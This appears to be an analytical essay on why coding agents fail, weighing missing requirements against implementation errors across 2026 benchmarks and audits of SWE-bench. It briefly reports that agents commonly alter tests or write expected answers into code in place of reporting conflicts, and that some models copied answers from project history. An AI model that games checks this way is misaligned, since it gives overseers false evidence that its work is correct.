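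If rework takes no time, r falls to zero and the total falls to about 12.9 minutes. It doesn't fall further because someone still has to discover that the software is wrong. An O'Reilly article on agentic development likewise argues that when people give agents rough goals and correct the results, someone still has to decide whether the results match the real goal. Rework also involves more than rewriting code. Bhati's list of delivery costs includes repeated tests, security checks and review, and a team may have to do all of these again after a correction.

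Faster rework could even increase the total time a company spends on mistakes if people respond by giving agents more tasks. Two tasks at about 12.9 minutes each take 25.9 minutes, slightly more than one task did when rework took an hour.

In this example, better detection saves more time than instant rework would. If the agent catches 90 percent of flaws instead of 35, the time lost per task falls to about 5.7 minutes, even though r is still an hour. If the agent also asked a needless question about every sound instruction, the loss would be about 8.5 minutes. But these figures depend on questions being answered quickly. If an agent working overnight stops at its first question and waits until morning, the delay could be far longer than five minutes. If a were 60 minutes, the agent that always asks would lose about 62 minutes per task, and the original agent about 38.

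The model leaves out the harm a flaw does before anyone discovers it. If the shop wrongly refuses refunds for a month, the lost customers may matter more than two hours of staff time, and having an agent rewrite the code in a minute won't bring them back. The model also assumes that people answer questions correctly and that every caught flaw leads to a question, but an agent might sometimes correct a flaw without asking.

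People who expect the old pattern to return think p will stay high. They also expect h to be large because flawed code looks finished and passes its own tests, and they expect the number of tasks and the harm per flaw to grow as agents do more. People who expect the pattern to weaken think r will be close to zero and, just as importantly, that working versions will keep h small. People who trust agents to catch the flaws expect d to be high, and they don't expect agents to ask so many needless questions (f), or such costly ones (a), that the savings disappear.

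## How much coding-agent failure comes from the instructions

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much failure comes from missing requirements by giving AI models the same 100 software jobs with and without the complete requirements. The jobs were based on real commissions from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. When two models received the complete requirements, about 70 percent of their failures disappeared. But the researchers chose jobs whose opening requests left a lot out, so missing requirements probably cause a smaller share of failures under ordinary instructions.

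### Supplying the missing requirements

Each original job had paid at least $4,000 and involved at least 20 messages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra extracted the requirements that mattered for delivery, 512 in all, from the clients' first requests and the conversations that followed. Two reviewers with industry experience cross-checked the tasks. Each test has four steps.

1. The coding agent receives the incomplete request and a folder with some files and data.
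2. The agent questions a simulated client, an AI model that has the complete requirements but answers only what the agent asks. Another AI model checks each answer before the agent sees it.
3. When the agent decides that it knows enough, it writes the software without further contact.
4. The researchers run acceptance tests on the software. The agent passes the task only if the software passes every test.

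Of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 67 percent of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash did worst, with 39 percent. The researchers also ran GLM-5.3 Flash and another cheap model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with no client contact and with the complete requirements supplied at the start:

| | No client contact | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
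| Tasks passed, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Single requirements met, GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 83% | 93% |
| Single requirements met, GLM-5.3 Flash | 36% | 78% | 91% |

Luna failed 94 percent of the tasks with no client contact and 25 percent with complete requirements. Complete requirements therefore removed 69 of Luna's 94 points of failure, or 73 percent:

94 points of failure = 43 removed by asking questions + 26 more removed by complete requirements + 25 that remained

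For Flash, the same sum is 95 = 34 + 32 + 29, so complete requirements removed 69 percent of the failures. These figures are approximate because there were only 100 tasks. The 26 points in Luna's sum, for example, could plausibly be from 14 to 37.

These percentages don't measure how often instructions cause failure in everyday work, because the researchers needed incomplete requests. They also withheld some details that the tests depended on, such as the program's starting command and output format. An agent that built a sensible program with a different starting command would fail, whereas a real client might just learn the command. The all-or-nothing scoring also makes the effect look larger. Luna met 38 percent of individual requirements without any contact, but each task has three to seven requirements, and missing one fails the whole task.

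The experiment does show how valuable complete requirements can be. Luna passed 75 percent of tasks with them, while Astra, a much stronger model, passed 67 percent when it had to ask for them. The gap is small enough to be due to chance, but in the runs where the models asked questions, Luna cost about 10 cents a task and Astra more than $5.

The agents could have asked for more, but they stopped asking questions when the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could sometimes work out the rest from the files. The remaining failures are arguably the fault of either the client, who left the requirements out, or the agent, which didn't ask for them.

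Agents also failed to meet requirements that they understood. In a separate run that started from the same conversation, each model answered questions about what the client wanted. Astra correctly explained about two-thirds of the requirements that its software failed to meet, while Luna and Flash each explained about one-third of theirs. In one task, Luna correctly answered that badly formed historical data should produce an error. But its code converted the data to a list before checking it, which turned an invalid empty input into a valid one, so no error appeared. This was an ordinary implementation bug that a better specification would not have prevented.

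### Asking before coding and asking during it

Li and colleagues also ran the experiment here that comes closest to testing the effect of delay. They gave Luna and Flash the same 100 tasks but let them alternate between asking questions and writing code, while keeping the code they had already written.

| | Questions before coding | Questions during coding |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 26% |
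| GLM-5.3 Flash | 39% | 13% |

Luna passed 30 tasks only when it asked first, and seven only when it could ask along the way. Flash passed 29 and three, respectively. When they could ask along the way, both models also explained the requirements less well afterwards. Luna's explanation score fell from 72 to 59 percent and Flash's from 73 to 51.

The researchers suggest that an agent may confuse its earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. If so, the cause would be similar to the one Boehm and McConnell described for human teams. For example, an agent might assume a shop's refund period starts with the order and write three functions on that basis. When the client then says it starts at delivery, the agent might correct two functions and leave the third unchanged.

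However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of a late answer. The agents decided what to ask and when, so those that could ask during coding may have asked fewer or worse questions. The poorer explanations are consistent with this, since an agent cannot explain a rule it never learned. A cleaner test would give every agent the same answers and vary only when they arrived. The experiment also tested only two cheap models, and stronger ones may be better at revising their own code.

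Luna's pass rate fell by 23 points, but the test did not record how much code Luna rewrote or how long a person would have needed to fix the failed software. The result therefore cannot provide a cost-to-fix ratio.

This still counts against giving an agent rough instructions and correcting it as it works. The best objection is that the simulated client knew everything from the start, whereas real clients often learn what they want by looking at working software. The original Upwork conversations partly support that objection. Where new requirements emerged after the first request, an average of 69 percent appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The other 31 percent came later, so an agent that had stopped asking questions by then would have missed them.

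### Tracing each failure to a stage

In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests and looked for the point where each failed attempt went wrong. The 163 tasks are real bug reports and feature requests from 31 open-source Python and Java projects. The researchers combined three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) with six models and ran each combination twice on every task. On average, the agents solved 31.5 percent of the tasks.

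One task comes from OpenRefine, a tool for cleaning up data. A user reported that OpenRefine removed spaces from the ends of values when importing tab-separated files, even if the user had switched that off. The report didn't say whether the import of comma-separated files should change too. The developer who fixed the bug left that import unchanged, so the researchers recorded "change only the tab-separated import" as an unstated requirement. The average task has 4.5 unstated requirements.

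The researchers then gave an AI judge the record of each failed run, the unstated requirements and a reference plan for the change. The judge labelled each failure with the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong: understanding the requirements, planning, writing the code, or something else, such as running out of time. People also labelled 50 of the failed runs, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 46.

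By this method, 46.7 percent of all runs failed mainly in clarification or planning. Since 68.5 percent of runs failed, these two stages account for about 68 percent of failures:

46.7 ÷ 68.5 = 0.68

Misunderstood requirements were the largest cause of failure for most combinations of agent and model, ranging from 24.5 to 46.0 percent of runs. Planning failures ranged from 5.5 to 17.8 percent.

We shouldn't conclude that bad instructions caused 68 percent of the failures. Planning is the agent's job, and it can go wrong even when the request is good. Assigning each failure to the earliest stage that went wrong also undercounts coding errors. If an agent misses a requirement and separately writes a coding bug, the judge counts only the missed requirement, even though the bug alone would have made the code fail.

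The share of runs that the judge attributed to misunderstood requirements also varies between agents that received the same instructions, so the wording of the requests cannot explain the difference. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the share was 26.4 percent for Codex and 40.5 percent for Claude Code, although the two agents solved almost the same proportion of tasks (40.5 and 39.3 percent, respectively).

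Hindsight is the more basic problem, as it was when people classified older defects. An AI model listed the unstated requirements after reading the developer's finished code, the tests and the discussion. Finished code reflects one set of choices, and the developer could often have made others.

As precautions, Zhou and colleagues removed points that gave away implementation details, had two team members review every reference, and told the judge to accept different plans that achieved the same thing. But the reviewers could also refer to the finished code. Codex covered only 42 percent of the points on code structure and naming, one of the six categories of unstated requirement. A project's conventions sometimes dictate those choices and sometimes leave them open. A stronger check would be to ask developers who had never seen the finished code what they would need to know before starting.

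### A study that blames the requirements much less

*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu et al., 2026) found that misunderstood requirements explained only a small share of failures. It shares seven authors with *SWE-RPG*. Its 100 tasks come from large systems such as Kubernetes and the programming language Python. For each task, the agent receives the proposal that the project's developers discussed before making the change, rather than a short bug report. These proposals average about 5,000 words. The best agents fully completed 14 percent of the tasks.

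The researchers divided the blame for each failed solution among seven activities. Averaged over 28 combinations of agent and model, they attributed about 6 percent each to understanding the requirements and planning, and 33 percent to finding the right places in the code. Agents typically changed only some of the files that needed changing.

The contrast is partly due to the tasks. A 5,000-word proposal includes many details that a bug report leaves out, and a system with millions of lines of code is hard to search. The studies also count causes differently. *LoLBench* can divide a failure among several causes, while *SWE-RPG* attributes it entirely to the earliest one. If an agent updates the shop's returns page but overlooks the warehouse screen, one researcher could say that it failed to find the code and another that it misunderstood the scope of the request.

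Peng and colleagues also tested adding more detail to the proposals. They gave three agents a list of files and a description of the programming interfaces, both taken from the finished solution. The best agent's success rate rose from 14 to 34 percent, and the other two agents' rates rose from 3 to 25 percent and from 1 to 17 percent. These gains are large, but the added details come from a solution that a person writing the request would not yet have. Even with them, the best agent failed on 66 percent of the tasks.

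*RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion with older models that had to write whole programs from a description and design diagrams. The results depended heavily on detailed designs. Software had generated those diagrams from the finished programs, so the agents were again given decisions that someone normally has to make during the work.

### Clear requirements that agents miss

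Sometimes the instructions state a requirement and the agent overlooks it. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on building or extending web applications from descriptions of what users should be able to do. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did best, producing a fully correct result on the first attempt 46 and 42 percent of the time, respectively.

*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the failure analysis for *ViBench* traced a substantial proportion of failures to omitted or misunderstood requirements rather than mistakes in implementation, but gives no percentage. It also describes the requirements documents as thorough, which suggests that the agents were at fault. If so, these failures were implementation bugs, even if careless reading caused them.

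A chat service that Shukla and colleagues tested shows how this happens. Its requirements said that a member with the right permission could remove anyone who did not outrank them, so two members of equal rank could remove each other. The agent that built the service implemented this rule in two places. The code that removed members followed it, but the code that displayed the "remove" button hid it when the ranks were equal. A testing agent that had read only the code noticed the inconsistency but proposed changing the removal code, which was already correct, while a testing agent that had started from the requirements proposed the correct repair.

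That is a good argument for written requirements, because they let someone decide which piece of code is wrong, but it is poor evidence that people write bad ones. Any study that groups all "misunderstood requirements" together is likely to mix flawed instructions with sound ones that an agent misread. A clearer specification helps when the instructions are flawed, but may do little when the agent misreads sound ones.

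### Tests that reject correct solutions

The best counts of overly narrow requirements come from audits of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Each task gives the agent a real problem report from an open-source project and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests, usually from the developer's own fix, determine whether the agent succeeded. These tests are in effect requirements that the agent cannot read, and a test that checks for one particular solution can fail an agent whose software works.

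OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 38.3 percent for descriptions that left out too much and 61.1 percent for tests that might reject valid solutions. In one task, a user pointed out that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test required the function to display a warning that the setting was deprecated, in the exact words the developers had chosen in a later discussion that the agent could not see.

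These percentages are probably too high. Three people reviewed each task, and OpenAI used the most severe of the three judgements because it wanted a clean set of tasks more than an accurate count. It discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks for one reason or another, then built a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified, from the rest.

Many flaws survived. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI chose these because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious problems in 59.4 percent, or 82 tasks:

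| Problem | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details that a correct solution does not need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for behaviour that the description never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other problems | 5.1% | 7 |

One task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had tests that were too narrow. A user asked for diagrams that included the types of a program's variables. The hidden tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that the developer had chosen and that wasn't in the request. An agent could produce correct diagrams and still fail because it gave its function a different name.

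A task from sympy, a mathematics library, had missing requirements instead. The developer had fixed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the agent mentioned only one. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4 percent applies to tasks that were hard for o3, and flawed tasks are more likely to be hard. The 82 flawed tasks are 16 percent of all 500, though OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Flawed tasks could make up a much larger share of failures. The best published score at the time was 80.9 percent, which leaves about 95 failures. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, apparently with the help of solutions in its training data. If the best-scoring model solved a similar number of the flawed tasks and failed the rest, those tasks caused roughly half of its failures.

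OpenAI then recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

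Models can pass broken tasks. The best models reached 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, so if only 70 percent of the tasks are sound, they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tests check too little, so they accept incomplete work. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models had also copied the answer from the project's history. Datacurve, which makes a competing test, estimated that SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24 percent of correct solutions and accepted 8.5 percent of wrong ones, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve based this estimate on only 30 tasks and used an AI judge to decide which solutions were correct.

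The audits matter for *SWE-RPG* because it also uses tests from developers' finished fixes. The researchers checked by hand that their tests targeted the intended behaviour, but a test that does so can still accept only one way of achieving it. Some failures they attribute to missed requirements could therefore be acceptable solutions that a narrow test rejected. Li and colleagues guarded against this in *SWE-Clar* by writing a second correct program for every task and confirming it passed.

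Outside a benchmark, a project's maintainer would probably have accepted the pylint diagrams, perhaps after asking for a different function name. The audits therefore show that benchmarks exaggerate how often agents fail, but they provide little evidence about the harm that narrow instructions do at work. An agent at work can usually read the narrow instruction, and the risk is that it will follow it, for example by refunding only customers who paid by credit card.

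### Do written instructions help?

Many teams now keep standing instructions for agents in a file such as AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help, using 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written one. The study ran four combinations of agent and model with the developers' file, with no file, and with one written by AI.

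The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance. AI-written files lowered it by 2 points on the same tasks and by half a point on SWE-bench tasks, but neither drop was statistically significant. Context files raised the cost of running the agents by more than 20 percent on average. The agents generally followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more without solving noticeably more tasks.

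This does not show that clear requirements are useless, because the agents already had them. Many of the original problem reports were too vague to test, so the researchers had an AI model rewrite all of them with precise specifications of the expected behaviour. The files mostly told the agents how to work in the project. The tests also did not measure whether agents followed a team's conventions, which is a main reason to write such a file. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting the files to what an agent could not learn elsewhere, such as unusual coding practices.

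*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and Ganhotra, 2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models worked on SWE-bench tasks under eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agents solve more problems, and periodic reminders of it helped further, but a poor plan left them worse off than no plan. Even relevant extra steps could hurt when added near the start, especially if they did not fit the way the model normally solved problems.

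The researchers changed the plan and observed the results, which is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a judge's opinion about where a run went wrong. SWE-bench's flawed tests also matter less here because the researchers used the same tests for every version of the plan. But these plans set out the phases of the work, not what the software should do, so a mistake in one differs from a mistaken refund rule. An agent without a plan falls back on habits from its training, but it can't work out from those habits when a particular shop's refund period begins.

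Agents don't always carry out good instructions either. *Waypoint* (2026), a study of a tool for planning work with coding agents, traced what happened to commitments developers added to the agents' plans. One developer wanted the agent to restructure some code so that nobody would have to change 83 places individually. The agent created the new module as planned but connected only one place to it. Another plan explicitly ruled out one way of ordering a list, and the agent used it anyway. Someone who saw only the finished software might have concluded that the developers had forgotten to include these instructions.

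### From a share of failures to a cost

None of these studies measures what it would cost to put the failures right. The *SWE-RPG* figures show why that matters. Out of every 100 runs, about 47 failed in clarification or planning and about 22 failed for other reasons, mostly coding. Three invented assumptions about repair time give very different results:

| Assumed repair time | Share of total repair time due to clarification and planning |
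|---|---|
| Every failure takes equally long | 68% |
| Clarification and planning failures take three times as long | 87% |
| Other failures take three times as long | 42% |

In older records from human projects, a requirements error seems to take perhaps two or three times as long to repair as a coding error, close to the middle row. But the last row is quite possible for an agent. In the OpenRefine task, a person could add the sentence "leave comma-separated files as they are" and run the agent again. An average run in *SWE-RPG* took eight and a half minutes and cost $1.59. A subtle coding bug might survive several new attempts, because there is no missing instruction for the person to add.

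Benchmarks also leave out the work of discovering the mistake. Their hidden tests reveal a failure as soon as the agent finishes, but at work nobody has tests that contain the rules missing from the instructions. The cost model above allowed an hour for discovering each missed flaw. The plans in *Waypoint* give some idea of how much checking remains for people. Of 210 conditions that the finished software had to meet, 49 needed human judgement, and nobody had evaluated those by the end of the runs.

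Failures that go unnoticed may also take more time and money to fix as agents build on them. Zhong and colleagues found that errors compounded when models added features to applications they had built themselves, and seven of the nine models did worse in that situation. This resembles the old account of how a mistake spreads through later work, but the result covers all kinds of mistakes, not just requirements errors. To measure a cost-to-fix ratio for agents, someone would have to plant a wrong requirement in some projects and a coding bug in others, reveal each error after the agent had added one feature or ten, and record the time and money spent on the repair.

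## Whether agents find flaws in a specification before coding

When researchers ask current coding agents to review a design before anyone builds it, the best agents find roughly half the flaws that expert reviewers found. Agents often fail to notice what the author left out, and omissions are the most common flaws. They also tend to report flaws that aren't there.

The most direct evidence comes from *SLR-Eval*, the test that supplied the Kubernetes example above. Most coding benchmarks can't measure whether agents find flaws in a specification because they assume it is correct. *SLR-Eval* examined 26 public benchmarks that AI companies reported with new models in the year to October 2026, and 24 of them fixed the required behaviour in advance. On one of these, SWE-bench Verified, the best agents reached 97 percent by September 2026, but that score is very little evidence of whether they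 would notice a bad request.

### How the scoring works

In a project like Kubernetes, someone who wants to make a major change first publishes a design proposal. The maintainers then criticise it in public until they accept a revised version. *SLR-Eval* uses 58 such proposals from seven open-source projects, including Linux, Kubernetes and the programming languages Python and Rust. The researchers turned the discussions into 1,726 criteria, of which 904 describe a flaw that the reviewers raised and 822 describe a change they agreed on. AI models drafted the criteria, and two researchers checked each one against the original discussion.

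Each test has four steps.

1. The agent receives the original proposal and the project's code as it stood when the proposal appeared. For most projects it can also read earlier proposals and the discussions about them. It has no internet access.
2. The agent lists the flaws it sees and suggests a change for each. It can take as long as it likes and list as many flaws as it likes.
3. Three AI models compare the list with every criterion, three times each. A verdict is +1 if the list meets the criterion, −1 if the list contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The median of the nine verdicts counts.
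4. The researchers average the results, giving more weight to the more important criteria.

In the Kubernetes task, for example, four related criteria concern a time limit and have weights of 2, 2, 2 and 3. The best agent met one of the criteria with weight 2 and the one with weight 3, so its score for that topic was:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 1) ÷ (2 + 2 + 2 + 3) = 0.56

The same kind of averaging combines the topics into a score for the task. An agent that met every criterion would score 1.

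A criticism that matches none of the criteria earns no credit and no penalty. The maintainers may have overlooked a real flaw, and no expert has considered the point, so the researchers can't tell whether the agent is right. They do penalise agents for contradicting the experts, to discourage guessing. At its high-effort setting, Grok 4.6 contradicted the experts about twice per task, which reduced its score from 0.304 to 0.223.

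This is a reasonable way to grade an open-ended review, but it leaves most false alarms out of the score. An agent could add 20 baseless concerns to its list without lowering its score, as long as none contradicted an expert decision, but someone using that agent at work would have to read all 20.

### Three flaws in one proposal

The author of the Kubernetes proposal wanted "gang scheduling", the all-or-nothing rule from the earlier example, to stop two jobs from each holding processors that the other needs. The maintainers objected to three of the author's decisions:

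| What the author proposed | What was wrong | Kind of flaw | What the maintainers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| An application can divide its parts into several groups, and the scheduler handles each group separately | No rule for whether one group may run when another group in the same application can't | Omission | Groups are independent, and parts that need each other must share a group |
| The scheduler places one part at a time and holds its processor until the whole group has a place | Two groups can still take two processors each and block one another | Defeats the purpose | A later release will find places for the whole group at once |
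| Each application sets its own time limit for holding processors | In Kubernetes, administrators control how applications share a cluster | Conflicts with the existing system | Remove the setting from applications |

A reviewer could find the second flaw by working through what happens when two groups each need all four of a cluster's processors. The time limit doesn't solve the problem, because both groups can release their processors when it expires and then block each other again.

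To find the third flaw, a reviewer has to know who is supposed to control a Kubernetes cluster, which the proposal doesn't explain. Without that knowledge, the time limit looks normal. To find the omission, a reviewer has to think of a situation the proposal doesn't describe. For example, if an application has one group that processes data and another that displays the results, it is unclear whether the first should start when there is no room for the second.

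Claude Opus 5.5, the highest-scoring model, listed 32 flaws in this proposal and scored 0.525. It found that two groups could block each other, but it put off the whole-group solution to an unspecified later release, so it got no credit for that repair. It recommended removing the time limit from applications, as the maintainers did, but its reason was that the author hadn't defined when the limit started or what happened afterwards. It missed the danger that one application could hold processors that others needed, and it didn't address whether one group could run without another.

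### What the agents found

The 23 agents in the test are 13 models, some of them at several levels of reasoning effort. Here are five of the results:

| Agent and effort setting | Overall score | Finding flaws | Proposing changes | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 0.447 | 0.489 | 0.393 | $4.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 0.420 | 0.468 | 0.370 | $3.47 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 0.304 | 0.353 | 0.245 | $2.55 |
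| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 0.235 | 0.275 | 0.191 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, medium | 0.077 | 0.146 | 0.008 | $0.45 |

35.6 percent of the criteria were not met by any agent, so combining all 23 reviews would still have missed more than a third of what the maintainers raised or decided.

More reasoning effort greatly improved some models' scores, but not all. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly doubled its score between its medium and maximum settings, at about 15 times the cost. The maximum setting cost five dollars, which is very little compared with the cost of building a major feature on a bad design. GPT-6 Astra, however, scored slightly lower at its maximum setting than at the one below.

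Omissions made up 58 percent of the flaws that the maintainers raised, and the average agent found only 22.8 percent of them. That was the lowest rate for any of the four kinds of flaw in *SLR-Eval*, which also counts ambiguity, inconsistency and designs that fail to achieve their purpose. The average includes some weak models, though. The 23 agents' scores for finding flaws of all kinds average only about 0.29, so omissions were harder than other flaws, but agents missed most of the others too. (The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the scores weight flaws by importance.)

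Agents did even worse at finding flaws in a proposal's scope, rationale and main design decisions, catching an average of 11.1 percent. The Kubernetes maintainers raised one such objection, asking what a built-in feature would add to the scheduling tools people already used. Agents were much better at checking whether a change would break existing software. Claude Opus 5.5 found 65 percent of the flaws in that category at its maximum setting.

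Finding a flaw was easier than repairing it. When agents identified a flaw, they met only 47 percent of the criteria for the corresponding changes, and even Claude Opus 5.5 met 60 percent. Some of the rejected repairs may have been good, because an agent gets credit only for the solution that the maintainers chose. Difficulty with repairs matters less for many requirements errors, because the agent doesn't need to invent the answer. If it notices that the refund rules don't cover discounted bundles, it can ask the shop's owner.

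### Why a gap is harder to see than a mistake

A reviewer can check a faulty statement such as "30 days from the order" against the owner's policy or other parts of the specification. But if the refund rules omit bundles, there is no wrong phrase to check. The reviewer has to think of what customers might return, remember that the shop sells bundles, and notice that none of the rules cover them, which is much of the work of writing the specification.

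Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested this difference with answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. They added wrong answers to some keys and removed right answers from others, then asked AI models to review them. The models detected the wrong answers six to seven times as often as the missing ones. A measure that subtracts false alarms on faultless keys shows a smaller gap, with scores of 30 percentage points for wrong answers and 9 for missing ones. Most of the models were small enough for anyone to download and run, and the main experiments did not let them reason before answering, so the gap may be narrower for a current agent.

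In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models received a document and a copy with some passages deleted, and had to list what was missing. They did poorly, even though a simple comparison of the two texts would have solved the task. Finding omissions in a specification is harder because there is no complete version to compare it with.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI models transcripts of medical consultations and tested whether they would score a flawed note below a sound version of the same note. The models did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when the researchers had added or altered a fact, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when they had removed one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Changing the wording of the instructions or letting several models vote made little difference.

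Detection improved when the model listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. With one version of this method, the model flagged 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.2 percent of the sound notes. The detection rate was still low, but without the list, no method flagged incomplete notes reliably more often than complete ones. People may be less prone to this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

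An agent could review the refund rules in a similar way, by listing every type of product, payment and delivery and checking whether the rules cover each one. The clinical models could find the missing facts in the transcript, but an agent would need another source for its list, such as the shop's catalogue or existing code. If the owner plans to start selling bundles next month and hasn't told anyone, the agent would have to ask the owner to find out.

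Agents in *SLR-Eval* spent 36 to 65 percent of their actions inspecting code and only 6 to 16 percent consulting earlier proposals and discussions. The paper suggests that agents would find more flaws if they read more of a project's design history, where maintainers record their principles and the ideas they have rejected. This seems plausible for a flaw like the Kubernetes time limit, but the paper doesn't test it.

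### One agent against fifteen reviewers

The score of 0.447 compares the agent with a group of experienced reviewers, so it doesn't mean that the agent is less than half as good as a single engineer. On average, 15 people reviewed each proposal and made 94 comments between them, and they had worked on their projects for more than four years. A single engineer would also miss many of the flaws that such a group found, but the researchers didn't measure how many. An agent that recovers half of the group's objections for five dollars could be very useful to a small company whose alternative is a quick look by one busy colleague.

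Some of the missed criteria also depend on preferences that an outsider couldn't easily predict. The Kubernetes maintainers decided to keep the simple placement rule for the first release and replace it in the next. Another competent group might have waited until the better version was ready.

Other features of the test could make the scores too low or too high. One person judged that a sample of the agents' answers met 27.7 percent of the criteria and another judged that it met 32.3 percent, compared with 22.4 percent according to the AI judges, so the official scores are probably a little low. But they could also be too high, because the proposals date from 2014 to 2025 and the discussions about them are public. The researchers removed the later discussions from each agent's workspace, but a model may have read some of them during training.

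The instructions also told the agents to find every substantial flaw. An agent told to build the same proposal might not mention any. The researchers chose proposals that had prompted a lot of discussion and were eventually accepted by maintainers. These are major changes to complicated systems, so agents might do better on a short request for a returns page.

The test doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer and may score higher. But newer versions don't always do better on this test. At medium effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 and its successor, GPT-6 Sol, scored 0.135.

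### Tests with planted flaws

Before researchers had a test based on real reviews, they usually added flaws to sound programming exercises, which has the advantage that the flaws are known. The results from 2025 were poor, but the models tested are now far behind the best.

Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025), in *When Prompts Go Wrong*, made the descriptions of short Python exercises incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. One exercise asked for the volume of a triangular prism. When the researchers left out the word "triangular", a model assumed that the user would supply the area of the base, and wrote a function that was useless for the original purpose. Results for GPT-4 on one set of 164 exercises show how much each kind of flaw mattered:

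| Description | Exercises solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% |
| Incomplete | 45.1% |
| Ambiguous | 34.8% |
| Contradictory | 6.7% |

The last figure is weaker evidence against the models than it looks. If a description contains two incompatible requirements, the best response is to point out the conflict, but the researchers graded the code with the original exercise's tests, which give no credit for that. In a separate experiment, which is better evidence of whether models noticed the flaws, Larbi and colleagues gave the models 300 sound descriptions and 300 damaged ones and asked which were unclear. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.47. When the researchers asked what was wrong with a description, the models' explanations were nearly always unclear or irrelevant.

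Models did much better when told to look for errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Critical Thinking in LLM Code Generation*, planted 1,800 flaws by deleting information from exercises or adding misleading comments and hints. GPT-4.1 reported 23 percent of the flaws unprompted and 81 percent when told to check. For o4-mini, the figures were 12 and 71 percent. DeepSeek-R1 did best unprompted, at 57 percent.

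These models could evidently detect many flaws that they didn't report. Failing to report a flaw wasn't always a mistake, because a model can sometimes infer a deleted detail from the rest of the exercise. The higher figures may overstate how well the models detect flaws. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often a model given the same warning reported an error in a sound exercise, and a model that reported an error in every exercise would have scored 100 percent.

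Researchers have since studied agents that can change a project's files. The tool *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for conflicts between a task's description and its tests before the agent starts, because agents commonly alter the tests or write the expected answers into the code instead of reporting the conflict.

### Faults that are not there

Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, counted false alarms as well as missed flaws. They judged each of 13 requirements for a robotic device on the International Space Station against nine measures of quality, such as whether it was complete and had only one meaning. About 30 of the 117 judgements identified a flaw. Ten AI models then assessed the same requirements 100 times each.

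Claude Opus 4.7, which had the best balance of correct detections and false alarms among the Claude models, typically found 33 percent of the flaws and wrongly criticised 11 percent of the sound items. The second figure seems low, but there were far more sound items than flawed ones:

33% of 30 flaws = about 10 correct criticisms

11% of 87 sound items = about 10 false alarms

About half of the model's criticisms were wrong. GPT-5 found more of the flaws (47 percent) but wrongly criticised 24 percent of the sound items. Later GPT models found fewer flaws than GPT-5, another sign that newer models aren't always better reviewers.

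The model did especially badly with requirements that failed to reflect the underlying need. The published rates imply that it usually missed eight of the nine. This supports the earlier suspicion that agents will struggle with rules that are clear but wrong. Shefa and colleagues also report that it missed every unnecessary requirement, but the rates imply there was only one.

The study is small, and its "correct" answers are the consensus of three people. The models answered a single prompt with no examples, and they had no code or project history. A current agent with access to a project's files should have a better chance of telling a real problem from an imaginary one.

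Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models also often rejected correct programs when checking code against its requirements. They did so more often when the instructions asked for an explanation and a correction, possibly because asking for a correction suggests that something is wrong. If so, *SLR-Eval*, which asks for a change with every flaw, may encourage false alarms that its scoring does not count.

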